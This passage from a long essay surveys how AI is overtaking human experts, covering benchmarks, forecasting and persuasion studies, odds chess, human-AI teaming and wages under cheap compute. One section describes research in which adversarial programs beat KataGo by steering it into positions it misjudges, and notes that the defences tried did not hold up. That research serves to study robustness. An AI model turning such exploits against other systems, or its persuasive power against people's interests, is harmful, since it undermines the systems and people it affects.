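Scores on another test, ARC-AGI-3, have also risen quickly. The test consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules. People can solve all of them. When the test was released in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%, according to the revised version of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation measured 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September, the latter reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

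Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day, using software with OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models because it comes from software that is the same for every company. By that score, AI had not yet matched people, but it had gone most of the way in under six months.

The six months and the 49 years for chess aren't directly comparable. The chess figure covers the whole passage through the human range, starting with the first program that could play a full game. People who design a new test usually pick problems that current models fail, so the time from launch to a near-perfect score covers only the last part of that passage.

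A fair comparison would measure mathematics from the beginner level too, and the time it took depends on what counts as a beginner. Most of the GPT-3 models of 2020 could not do short sums, so language models took about six years to get from there to the Riemann hypothesis. But computer programs were already proving simple theorems in the 1950s. Measured from then, mathematics took about seventy years, longer than chess.

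The open problems are better evidence that AI is speeding up, since nobody chose them with AI in mind. Companies choose which successes to announce, but they can't announce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis unless they have one. AI went from resolving its first somewhat famous conjecture to resolving the most famous one in six months, which the choice of tests can't explain. METR's time horizons have been doubling faster since 2024, which suggests a similar speed-up in software.

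Machines seem to be crossing the top of the human range faster than they used to in mathematics, and probably in software. But Grace is right that most measured crossings took decades, and the crossing in Go was slow overall but very fast at the end. Since fast progress at the top can follow decades of slow progress, the average speed of past crossings is a poor guide to how much warning experts will get.

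### Whether skill at mathematics carries over

Yudkowsky's argument was about intelligence in general, while all these records are about particular tasks. Whether they bear on his claim depends on how much a system that is brilliant at mathematics can do in other fields.

The economist Robin Hanson, who has argued with Yudkowsky about this for many years, thinks the answer may be not much. In a November 2026 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he asks how many dimensions intelligence has. If it has few, an AI becomes generally intelligent by acquiring a few powerful ways of learning, and can then quickly learn almost any job. If it has many, someone has to develop AI for each kind of work, and superhuman performance in mathematics doesn't bring superhuman management or nursing any closer.

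Hanson thinks ability probably has many dimensions. He thinks clever people mostly have better brain hardware, which lets them apply the same large stock of specific methods faster and more reliably, rather than a few general tricks that others lack. In his view, mathematics and code improved first because answers are easy to check, so models can practise on them at enormous scale, while most jobs offer no such check. Even if AI made explosive progress in mathematics and code, he expects it would take decades to spread through the economy.

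He also points out that AI has done little for most other jobs so far. Some of Hanson's readers replied that firms take time to reorganise and that colleagues have to review and trust what an AI produces. Slow adoption is therefore weak evidence about what AI could do. Hanson also says that AI firms' revenue has levelled off, which is doubtful. In September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, up from just over $40 billion in reports from August.

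Hanson accepts that people who are good at mathematics tend to learn other hard things well, and the opposing case starts from this fact. Long proofs also require planning, choosing between approaches and noticing mistakes, as does most skilled work. Understanding AI reports that Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". On this view, a system that can prove it probably has abilities that reach well beyond mathematics.

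The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because a person who is good at mathematics learned it with a brain that also handles everything else, after a fairly ordinary amount of practice. A model trained on a vast number of problems with checkable answers may be more like a student who has drilled for a single exam. METR's finding that models do worse on tasks that need judgement fits Hanson's view.

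ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence on the other side, because its games are unfamiliar and have little to do with mathematics, yet scores rose in the same months. But a computer can score those games too, so companies can train models on similar ones. A better test would be to give several models an unfamiliar job in which a computer can't score their practice, and see whether the models that are best at mathematics learn it faster.

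## How far above human performance can go, and what the margin buys

A system can be vastly better than people only at tasks where people fall well short of the best possible result, and the extra ability matters only if the better result is worth something. People can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but nobody knows how far they fall short of the best possible results in forecasting, persuasion or medicine.

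### Where ceilings come from

Some outcomes depend on chance. Forecasters often measure their errors with the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability they gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). A perfect score is 0, and someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question gets 0.25. If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster says f, the expected score is

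$$p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

The first term is the same for every forecaster. For an event with a 70% chance, it is 0.21. A forecaster who says 80% adds only 0.01, which is the most a better forecaster could remove.

But what looks like chance may be missing information. Suppose half the events that seem to have a 70% chance really have a 90% chance, and the other half 50%. Someone who can tell them apart will score 0.17 on average instead of 0.21. Better data or a better theory can lower the floor, though analysis may be unable to reveal some facts, such as a decision that a president has told nobody about.

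In chaotic systems, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends useful forecasts by only about ten days. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for AI Impacts, that chaos puts some predictions beyond any intelligence. Weather forecasts become worthless about 15 days ahead, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* in the Hindustan Times. Chaos limits control less than prediction, because a controller can correct errors as they arise, as a pilot does when hit by an unexpected gust.

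Computation has a similar limit. For some problems, every known method takes exponentially longer as the problem grows. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items. Most of these limits are unproved. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a basic problem in logic takes exponential time in the worst case. Even if the conjecture is true, a good approximate answer is often enough. For example, a delivery company can usually manage with a route that is close to the shortest.

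Other knowledge has to come from experiments, which take time however clever the experimenter is. For example, a trial may need to follow patients for ten years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Both improved through repeated practice, but AlphaZero needed a few hours and the cars over two decades, because mistakes on the road are dangerous. They expect similar limits on learning about drugs or economic policy, since societies won't allow unlimited experiments on people.

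Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts most of these limits but still expects large gains. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he asks about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much an extra unit of it adds to a task when everything else stays the same. The answer depends on what else the task needs, such as data or time for cells to grow. He guesses that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He expects these systems to think 10 to 100 times faster than people and to run in millions of copies, so even his optimistic estimate of a tenfold speedup implies sharply diminishing returns. He also thinks intelligence can find ways around some of the limits over time, for example by designing experiments that need fewer steps.

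Genewein and colleagues caution that an ASI would not be omnipotent. They say nobody can be certain it would cure ageing, upload human brains or restore the climate, though they don't claim these things are impossible. The limit on performance differs between tasks, and for most of the tasks people care about, the only way to find it is to see where progress stops.

### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

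Narayanan and Kapoor think people are already close to the best possible performance at two skills. They accept that machines far outperform people at chess, because chess rewards fast calculation, but they think few real tasks reward it. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people can build narrow tools for the fast parts and stay in charge of the rest. They think most of the remaining error in many other areas is "irreducible".

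In April 2025 they therefore predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)" or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". The prediction applies particularly to teams of humans, and especially if they have simple automated tools.

The prediction has no numerical threshold, and they concede in their essay that it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human failings, such as impatience or slight overconfidence in probabilities. It is still more testable than most claims in this debate. Scott Alexander, who disagrees with them about most things, calls it "a great test case" in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. If AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and then stops improving, he thinks they may also be right about persuasion and research. If AI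 far surpasses those forecasters, he would expect the same in other skills.

### Forecasting results in 2026

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hundreds of people and programs had entered the forecasting website's summer contest, which included questions on oil prices and limits on data centres. AI systems also came second and fifth, Hindustan Times reported. In the spring contest, people took the first two places and an AI came third. Metaculus users had given a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer contest, according to Astral Codex Ten.

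Who tops such a table depends partly on luck, and an open contest doesn't necessarily attract the best people. Metaculus also runs a series called FutureEval, in which a team of ten professional forecasters, the Pros, competes with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score against the Pros for each season. Zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

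| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots caught up within a year. Luck could easily explain the gap in the latest season, since two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. For the spring, *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots may have been anywhere from slightly better to clearly worse. Human pros still took the top four places in the summer, but only six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

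A third comparison also points to a tie. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's test. The best of them, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets, which depend more on judgement about single events than the test's other questions. But the institute had last collected human forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them.

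Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in that round worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but the objection bears directly on the prediction, which was mainly about teams. *Not So Fast* also points out that forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. A system that copies the market can match good forecasters without any judgement of its own. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions, in which superforecasters consistently beat the market and an AI only matched it.

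The FutureEval comparison partly addresses the point about teams, because the Pros were a current team and the bots came within a fraction of a point of them. None of these results refutes the prediction, since AI that ties with trained people has not meaningfully outperformed them. The questions also covered much more than geopolitics, and the Cup looks only about four months ahead. But the bots trailed by a lot in early 2025, and now that they have tied, the next few seasons will be a proper test of the prediction.

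Conditional and long-range forecasts matter more to governments than questions such as the price of oil in September, but they are hardly tested. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that about a year earlier AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash. The researchers he spoke to thought that AI was still behind the best people at these. Long-range forecasts are even harder to check because the results take longer to arrive.

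### How much room there is above the best forecasters

The computer scientist Daniel Reeves argues that there isn't much room above human performance. In a 2010 study, he and his co-authors found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on box-office revenue. Perhaps the models had already captured most of what anyone could know about the outcomes in advance.

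Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues try hard to make results unpredictable, using salary caps and drafts to even out the teams. Markets in the sports study beat answering 50% to everything by only 0.04 Brier points, while the Metaculus Pros, who mostly forecast geopolitics, beat it by 0.13. If all the Pros' questions were yes-or-no, their score would be about 0.12. Perfect foresight would score 0, but nobody knows how much of the 0.12 is due to chance and how much to human error.

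Alexander estimates how much forecasting could still improve using a scale on which the average person scores 0, professional forecasters about 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster 100. If AI beat people by as much as markets beat the simple models, it would reach 56. If it beat the best team by as much as that team says it beats ordinary superforecasters, it would reach 65. Both estimates assume that a past improvement will repeat itself, which is a reasonable starting point but isn't evidence of how good AI forecasting can get. Alexander puts the probability that AI will go far beyond the best people at about 70%.

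Before the 2026 results, Narayanan and Kapoor had replied in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, to an earlier version of Alexander's criticism. They say they never meant the irreducible error to be a fixed number. Better polling and better training both lower it, and some of that training may come from AI. They claim that forecasting needs little computation compared with chess, so a trained team with fairly simple tools can get nearly everything out of the available data.

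This makes the claim more plausible and harder to refute. If people may use every new AI system as a tool, AI can outperform them only by doing better than people who are using it. The stricter original wording allows only "simple automated tools", and a team that consults the best forecasting AI on every question goes well beyond that.

AI that only matches human forecasters can still be worth a lot because it is faster and less expensive. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an AI forecast that takes ten minutes, Hindustan Times reports. Small advantages are also profitable when someone can use them many times. One developer of AI forecasters turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market for bets on events. When Alexander asked whether he could multiply his money by the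 same factor again, the developer said no, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. Profit in betting depends on how much better a forecaster is than the other bettors, and that advantage shrinks as they buy the same tools.

### Persuasion

The results on persuasion are more one-sided. In June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford released the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

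Debaters and canvassers are trained, and a threefold difference is meaningful. But the experiments don't settle whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests. Changing one's mind in a debate requires no sacrifice, and although donating costs money, people often give to charity because they want to. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this point about an earlier study, in which an AI tried to persuade people to give up a £20 bonus. They want to know whether AI can get people to do something dangerous or plainly bad for them, and a donation to a good cause is weak evidence about that.

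The prediction still holds as worded, but the reasoning behind it looks weaker. That reasoning was that AI would do no better than people because people were already near the limit. But a system tripled the results of professional canvassers, so they were not near the limit of what anyone can raise. The ceiling on persuading people to harm themselves may still be much lower, because the listener has strong reasons to resist and can walk away, ask a friend or wait a day.

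### Chess with pieces missing

Chess engines are so far ahead of people that the ordinary score no longer measures the margin. Handicap games, in which the engine starts without one of its pieces, measure it better. The largest handicap at which the engine still wins shows how much material its extra skill is worth.

The handicap an engine can overcome depends heavily on how it uses its skill. In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo, one of the strongest engines of the time, 5–1 when it started each game without a knight. An ordinary engine chooses its moves as if its opponent will find the best replies. When it is a knight down, it evaluates every line as losing, and it may choose one that is easy for a human to win.

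The developers of Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine, have since built versions specifically for games that the engine starts with pieces missing. These versions are designed to play against opponents who make mistakes, so they avoid exchanges and keep the position complicated. In fast games they have beaten grandmasters after starting without a knight, and strong amateurs after starting without a queen, a handicap most players would have thought hopeless.

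People do better against these bots in slow games because they have time to check for mistakes, and the engine needs their mistakes to win. A perfect opponent who was a knight ahead would beat any engine. With only a king left, Leela couldn't beat a beginner who knows how the pieces move. Great skill can make up for a serious disadvantage in resources, but only as far as the opponent's errors allow.

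The same skill is worth much less against a strong opponent. The best chess engines draw nearly all their games against each other from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers use unbalanced openings to get decisive results. An improvement that would let an engine give a grandmaster a handicap of one more pawn may barely improve its results against another engine.

Chess also fixes the resources at the start. A company or an army that is more skilled than its rivals can use its first gains to get more money or equipment, which a player who is a knight down cannot do. Odds chess may therefore understate how much a margin in skill helps over a long contest. It also overstates the benefit in another way, because both players see the whole board and the stronger one never has to guess at missing facts.

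### Weak spots in superhuman Go programs

A program can win nearly every game against strong players and still have a weakness that a much weaker player can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, a free Go program far stronger than any professional. Human amateurs could easily beat this second program, yet it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

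The attack led KataGo into an unusual kind of position, where it misjudged the safety of a large group of its own stones until it was too late to save them. People could also learn the method. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, used it to beat a top Go program repeatedly without computer help during the games.

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three ways to fix the weakness. They trained KataGo on positions from the attack, put it through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and tried a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers could still beat all three.

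Despite these results, KataGo still beats professionals who don't know the trick, and the attackers found it by playing a vast number of games against a copy that didn't learn from its losses. A rival who gets only one attempt, or faces a system that adapts, would have a much harder time. But KataGo had been far above human level for years before anyone noticed the flaw, so a very high rating earned against ordinary opponents is poor evidence that a system has no such flaws. Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI requires a system to outperform large groups of experts at nearly everything, and the system would have to do so while some of those experts were looking for its weak spots.

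## When a human partner stops improving the result

A person who loses every game to a machine may still be able to help it. Giving the AI a human partner and measuring the change is therefore a more sensitive test than asking which of them wins. The human contribution is

$$C = \text{score(human + AI)} - \text{score(AI alone)}$$

C is positive if the person improves the AI's result, zero if the person makes no difference, and negative if the AI would do better alone. When C is zero, the AI is "efficient" on Yudkowsky's ladder.

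### Why the sign can change

Suppose an AI gives the right answer a fraction *a* of the time, and its partner can overrule it. The partner corrects a fraction *c* of its mistakes and spoils a fraction *s* of its right answers. Then

$$C = c(1-a) - sa$$

The table shows what happens with a partner who corrects 30% of mistakes and spoils 5% of right answers.

| AI's accuracy alone | Mistakes corrected per 100 answers | Right answers spoiled | Net contribution |
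|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 3 | +9 |
| 80% | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| 90% | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| 98% | 0.6 | 4.9 | −4.3 |

The partner is equally skilled in every row. As the AI improves, the partner has fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil. The partner's contribution reaches zero when *a* equals c/(c + s), here about 86%. Accuracy changes smoothly through that point, but beyond it the best arrangement is to leave the partner out. In practice *c* probably falls too as the AI improves, because the last mistakes an AI makes tend to be hard for people to spot, so the partner would stop helping at a lower *a*.

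A human partner who never overrules the AI adds nothing to the result. People make the result worse only if they keep overruling a system that is usually right.

### Chess teams

Chess players ran this test for about twenty years. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov proposed that people and computers play as partners, which he called advanced chess. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), he recalls hoping for the highest level of chess ever played. He tried it against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998. Each man had an hour per game and the help of a program, and they tied 3–3. Neither faced a computer playing alone, so the match couldn't show how much the players added to their programs.

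Freestyle tournaments, which allowed any mixture of people and programs, were a better test. In 2005, two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, won the first in a series of eight, although many had expected grandmasters to do best. The same year, Arno Nickel, a German correspondence player, won two games and drew a third against Hydra, the most powerful chess computer of the time, in a match lasting many months.

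The human partners mostly directed the chess programs rather than trying to out-think them. Their usual job was deciding which program to follow when two disagreed, according to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024). They also ruled out some moves so that the program could spend its time on others, according to Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages Over Computers*.

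Even in those years, freestyle teams' advantage may have been modest. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, compared 850 performances by freestyle teams with 849 by programs alone, all from 2005 to 2008. Regan evaluated the moves with Stockfish 4, a program from 2013. Teams had 85 of the top 100 performances when he ranked them by how often they matched Stockfish's moves. When he ranked them by the average size of their errors, the teams did slightly worse than the programs, because one set of computer matches allowed more thinking time than the freestyle events.

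### Dating the turning point

The economist Tyler Cowen had held up these teams as a model for future work, but by November 2013 he thought their advantage might be ending. In a post quoted in Capitalist Imperialist Pig's *Rise of the Machines....Again* (2013), he wrote that the value of a human partner depended on the speed of play. In games of a minute or less, people had added nothing for some time. At 90 minutes a game, the best teams had beaten programs in about 2008 but perhaps no longer did. With a day for each move, people still helped, which makes sense because they had time to check an idea thoroughly before overruling the machine.

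In 2017 a program playing alone won a freestyle tournament called the Ultimate Challenge, and the best human–machine team came third. Kasparov still maintained that year that a team with the right operator could beat the best programs. One tournament is weak evidence, and Arbital's date of about 2016 had no source. In games of ordinary length, human partners probably stopped improving the result between 2008 and 2017, and nobody seems to have measured the date more precisely.

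Strong engines now work on quite different principles, so it matters again which one to trust in a given position. Human partners used to make that choice, but Marginal Revolution reported in 2024 that a program now makes it.

### Correspondence chess

People kept their advantage longest in correspondence chess, where players may use computers and can think about a move for days. Jon Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes a 2017 game in which he beat the Russian correspondence champion with a new twelfth move he had prepared beforehand. Other players and their programs had missed it because at first glance it loses a piece. Edwards says that neural-network engines have since made such wins very difficult. He thinks the main hope left for people is slow manoeuvring in blocked positions. He tried that in a game in the final of the 32nd world championship,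 which ended in a draw after he took 37 moves to make his opponent advance one pawn.

Edwards won the title anyway. The final lasted from 2020 to 2022, and 119 of its 136 games were draws, according to *32nd iccf wc statistics*. One player lost 13 of the other 17 games, apparently most of them by forfeit. Four of the 120 games that didn't involve him were decisive, and The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) counts just one of those as an ordinary win. Edwards won two games, one through an opponent's apparent clerical error and the other against the player who was forfeiting.

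The next final was even closer, with ten people sharing the title. The forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (Uski, 2023) records that the first 55 games to finish were all draws. Nine wins followed in December 2023, after one of the players died.

Despite all these draws, players might still be improving on the engine's moves. Chess is probably a draw with good play on both sides, so once every team plays almost perfectly, those improvements might never change a result. But players who want to win have found almost no way to do it, even with days for each move. In slow chess, the human contribution seems to have fallen to about zero and stayed there rather than becoming negative, since anyone can copy the engine's move and has plenty of time to reconsider a bad idea.

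### A hundred experiments outside chess

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for the same pattern in other work. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, whose participants included doctors, students and online workers. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together.

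The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between each team's performance and that of whichever member did better alone. A negative number means the team did worse.

| Results included | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Human alone was better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI alone was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
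| Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

Where the AI was better, the baseline is the AI alone, so −0.54 directly estimates the effect of adding a person. Where the person was better, the baseline is the person alone. The AI alone scored lower than that, so +0.46 understates the effect of adding a person to the AI. Whether adding a person helped depended on which of the two was more skilled, as it did in chess. The teams beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, so an AI can help its users while they make its results worse.

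In one study in the collection, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People working alone scored 55% on the reviews and 81% on the birds. Working with the AI, they scored 69% and 90%. By the formula above, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes on the birds and spoiled at least 5% of its right answers on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

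The results vary widely around these averages, which mostly describe one way of working together. In over 95% of cases, the person received the AI's advice and then made the final decision. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but with so few results the true effect could easily be zero or negative.

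The experiments are also old by AI standards. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so hardly any of them can have used it. In the *AppSci-Bench* comparison from 2026, people with a coding assistant usually did better than the same model alone. Only the better of two human attempts counted, which makes the human results look stronger. Still, the result fits the older pattern, since building an agent is creative work and leaves a person more to do than accept or reject an answer.

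### What a weaker partner can still add

A person who forecasts less accurately than an AI can still improve the result when their estimates are averaged, depending partly on whether they make the same errors. Suppose both are unbiased, and the person's typical error is twice as large as the AI's. If their errors are unrelated, the best weighted average has a mean squared error 20% lower than the AI's alone. A plain average has one 25% higher, because it gives the person too much weight.

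In general, a person's forecast improves the best weighted average as long as

$$\rho < \frac{\sigma_{\text{AI}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

where ρ is the correlation between their errors and each σ is the typical size of an error. (If the correlation is higher, the best weight on the person's forecast would be zero or even negative.) As the AI's errors shrink, a person needs to be more and more independent of it to add anything, and adds less even then. With errors ten times the AI's and no correlation, the improvement is about 1%. A forecaster who has just read the AI's forecast is unlikely to be that independent.

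Dividing up the work has a similar limit. A team gains by giving the human the parts they do better than the AI, or the parts that depend on something only they know, such as what a client wants. A vastly superhuman system would leave very few parts that the human does better. Parts that depend on the human's knowledge could last longer, although the AI could often just ask for it.

### Reasons to keep people who add no skill

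People can stay useful when C is zero, because a score measures only how well someone does a task, and somebody still has to choose the task. For example, a person still decides whether to play chess, even when an engine can find the best move.

Some work also requires a person to be accountable for it. Vaccaro and colleagues note that law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation, and then the useful comparison is between a person working with AI and a person working alone. If a doctor must sign every diagnosis and may change it, patients could get worse diagnoses than the AI would have given by itself. A doctor who never changed anything would avoid that problem but would provide little oversight. Whether people can supervise a more capable system at all is a separate question.

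People sometimes want a human even when a machine is better. Stafford observes in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that more people than ever play chess and watch the human world championship, long after machines became better at the game. Streaming and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* probably explain some of this, and it isn't clear that checkers or backgammon had a similar revival. Still, the audience for human chess didn't depend on humans being the best players. Wages depend a great deal on how many jobs resemble chess in this way.

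### Obsolescence or "co-superintelligence"

Genewein and colleagues considered and rejected a definition of ASI that applies the chess test to everything. Under this "human obsolescence" definition, C is virtually zero even when the partner is a large group of people.

They rejected it partly because people who use AI to extend their own abilities might keep adding something, so C could stay above zero long after AI became vastly superhuman. Their other reason, that someone would still have to use the system for things humans find worthwhile, is more an objection to the name than to the definition, because a system could gain nothing from human thinking and still need people to tell it what they want.

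Arvind Narayanan hopes instead for human and AI "co-superintelligence", the vision that ends AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of his July keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. He expects AI to amplify what people can do, and advises them to build skills that complement it, along with taste and judgement. He accepts that jobs will change radically, but thinks the reorganisation will take decades and that no single laboratory milestone will put everyone out of work. He makes an exception for a future break in the trend, for example through recursive self-improvement.

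Some evidence suggests that AI can make people better. Minkyu Shin and colleagues found in 2023 that professional Go players made better decisions after AlphaGo. But Go programs had moved much further ahead by then, so this improvement didn't make the players useful partners for them.

Freestyle chess was a small case of co-superintelligence, since for some years the best teams of people and programs played better than any person or program alone. That advantage ended partly because the rules of chess never change, so people couldn't move on to a new part of the game when programs took over the old one. The best reason to think partnerships will last longer elsewhere is that most work does change. They would last indefinitely only if people kept finding new parts of the work faster than AI learned to do them, and in chess a program took over even the job of choosing between programs.

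## Wages when AI is cheaper and better at every task

A person who is worse than an AI at every task and can't improve its answers may still be worth hiring, because each task the person does frees the AI to do something else. Economists call this comparative advantage. A worker has it in a task if they give up less by doing it than anyone else would, even if someone else does it better. But the upper limit on such a person's wage can be very low.

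### A worked example

Suppose an hour of compute (time on the computers that run an AI) yields either 100 contracts or 10 consultations, while an hour of a person's work yields either one contract or one consultation. In the time each takes to do one consultation, the AI could write ten contracts and the person could write only one, so the person should do consultations.

Say there are ten hours of compute and ten hours of human work, and clients want 50 consultations and as many contracts as they can get. Without people, the AI spends five hours on consultations and writes 500 contracts in the other five. If people also write contracts, the total is 510. If they take over ten consultations instead, the AI has another hour to write contracts, and the total is 600.

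No firm will pay a person more than the AI would cost for the same output. If r is the price of an hour of compute, and h and a are what a person and the AI produce in an hour of a given task, then

$$\text{wage} \le r \times \max\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)$$

where the maximum is over all the tasks the person can do. With compute at $100 an hour, an AI consultation costs $10, so the person can earn at most $10 an hour. With compute at $10 an hour, the cap is $1, although the person works as well as before. Pay can also be below the cap if more people offer consultations than clients want.

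| Change | Price of an hour of compute | AI consultations per hour | Most a person can earn per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 | 10 | $10 |
| Cheaper compute | $10 | 10 | $1 |
| AI better at consultations | $100 | 50 | $2 |
| Scarcer compute | $500 | 10 | $50 |

An AI that gets better only at contracts could help the person. If it wrote 1,000 contracts an hour and clients still paid $1 for each, firms would bid the price of compute up towards $1,000, and the cap would rise towards $100. But clients would probably pay less for each contract if there were ten times as many, which would undo some or all of the gain.

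The cap doesn't apply to tasks that society reserves for people. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. Pay in these jobs depends on demand for the service and how many people offer it. These jobs may not stay reserved for people. If AI judges became demonstrably fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify leaving cases to people.

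### When the cap is too low to live on

A person who needs $40 a day and works eight hours has to earn $5 an hour. In the example, the wage stays that high only while compute costs at least $50 an hour. If the price starts at $100 and halves every two years, it reaches $50 after two years. As the price passes $50, the wage drops only slightly, from just above $5 to just below it, but someone with no other income can no longer live by working. With a minimum wage of $8, the job would disappear sooner, once compute cost less than $80 an hour. Cheaper food and housing would postpone the problem, because whether people can live on the wage depends on the price of compute relative to the cost of living.

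The simple formula leaves out the effort of employing people. The AI needs six minutes for a consultation. If it has to spend three minutes briefing the person and checking the result, hiring the person saves only three minutes, and the cap halves to $5. If briefing and checking take six minutes, the person is worth nothing to the firm, however expensive compute is. Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* discusses a common comparison in which an AGI might still trade with people, as people might with ants, because its time has other uses. But an ant's help is worth having only if instructing the ant takes less time than doing the work.

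### From complement to substitute

The example holds everything fixed, but economists want to know how the price of compute and people's relative productivity change together. Robin Hanson's 2001 model, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, ranks jobs by people's advantage over computers. Computers first take the jobs where that advantage is smallest. The jobs complement each other, so when computers do some of them well, the rest become more valuable, and people's wages rise.

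In this model, the human wage equals what a computer earns multiplied by the human advantage in the job at the border between human and computer work, which is another form of the wage cap. As computers get cheaper, people move to jobs where their advantage is larger, and at first this raises wages despite the falling price of computers. But the model makes the crucial assumption that the human advantage has a maximum. As the advantage at the border nears that maximum, wages start to fall, eventually almost as fast as computer prices, and they may drop below subsistence. If the advantage had no maximum and grew quickly enough from job to job, wages could keep rising.

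Machines could take over most types of jobs quickly. Suppose people's advantage over machines is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the one at the 25th, computer prices halve every two years, and output per person grows by 22% a year. Machines would then go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years. With conservative settings in a simpler version of the model, economic growth rises from 4.3% a year to 45%. People who own a share of the machines could become rich while wages collapse. But wages could keep rising with the economy if those owners always spent a fixed share of their income on services that only humans can provide.

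Hanson also cited his earlier projection that the world economy would begin doubling every one or two years around 2025. He acknowledged that the projection was very uncertain, and the faster growth has not happened. This is stronger evidence against the date than against the mechanism.

### Weak links

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones gave a reason in 2019 why growth might stay modest even after machines take over most tasks. Production has weak links, necessary steps that limit the whole output when they are slow or poor. In a simple case with two equally important tasks, total output is

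$$Y = \frac{1}{1/Y_1 + 1/Y_2}$$

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task. Two units of each give an output of 1. If a machine then supplies the first task without limit, output only doubles, to 2. But the people who do the second task gain much more. They used to earn half of an output of 1, and now they earn nearly all of an output of 2, so their pay has roughly quadrupled.

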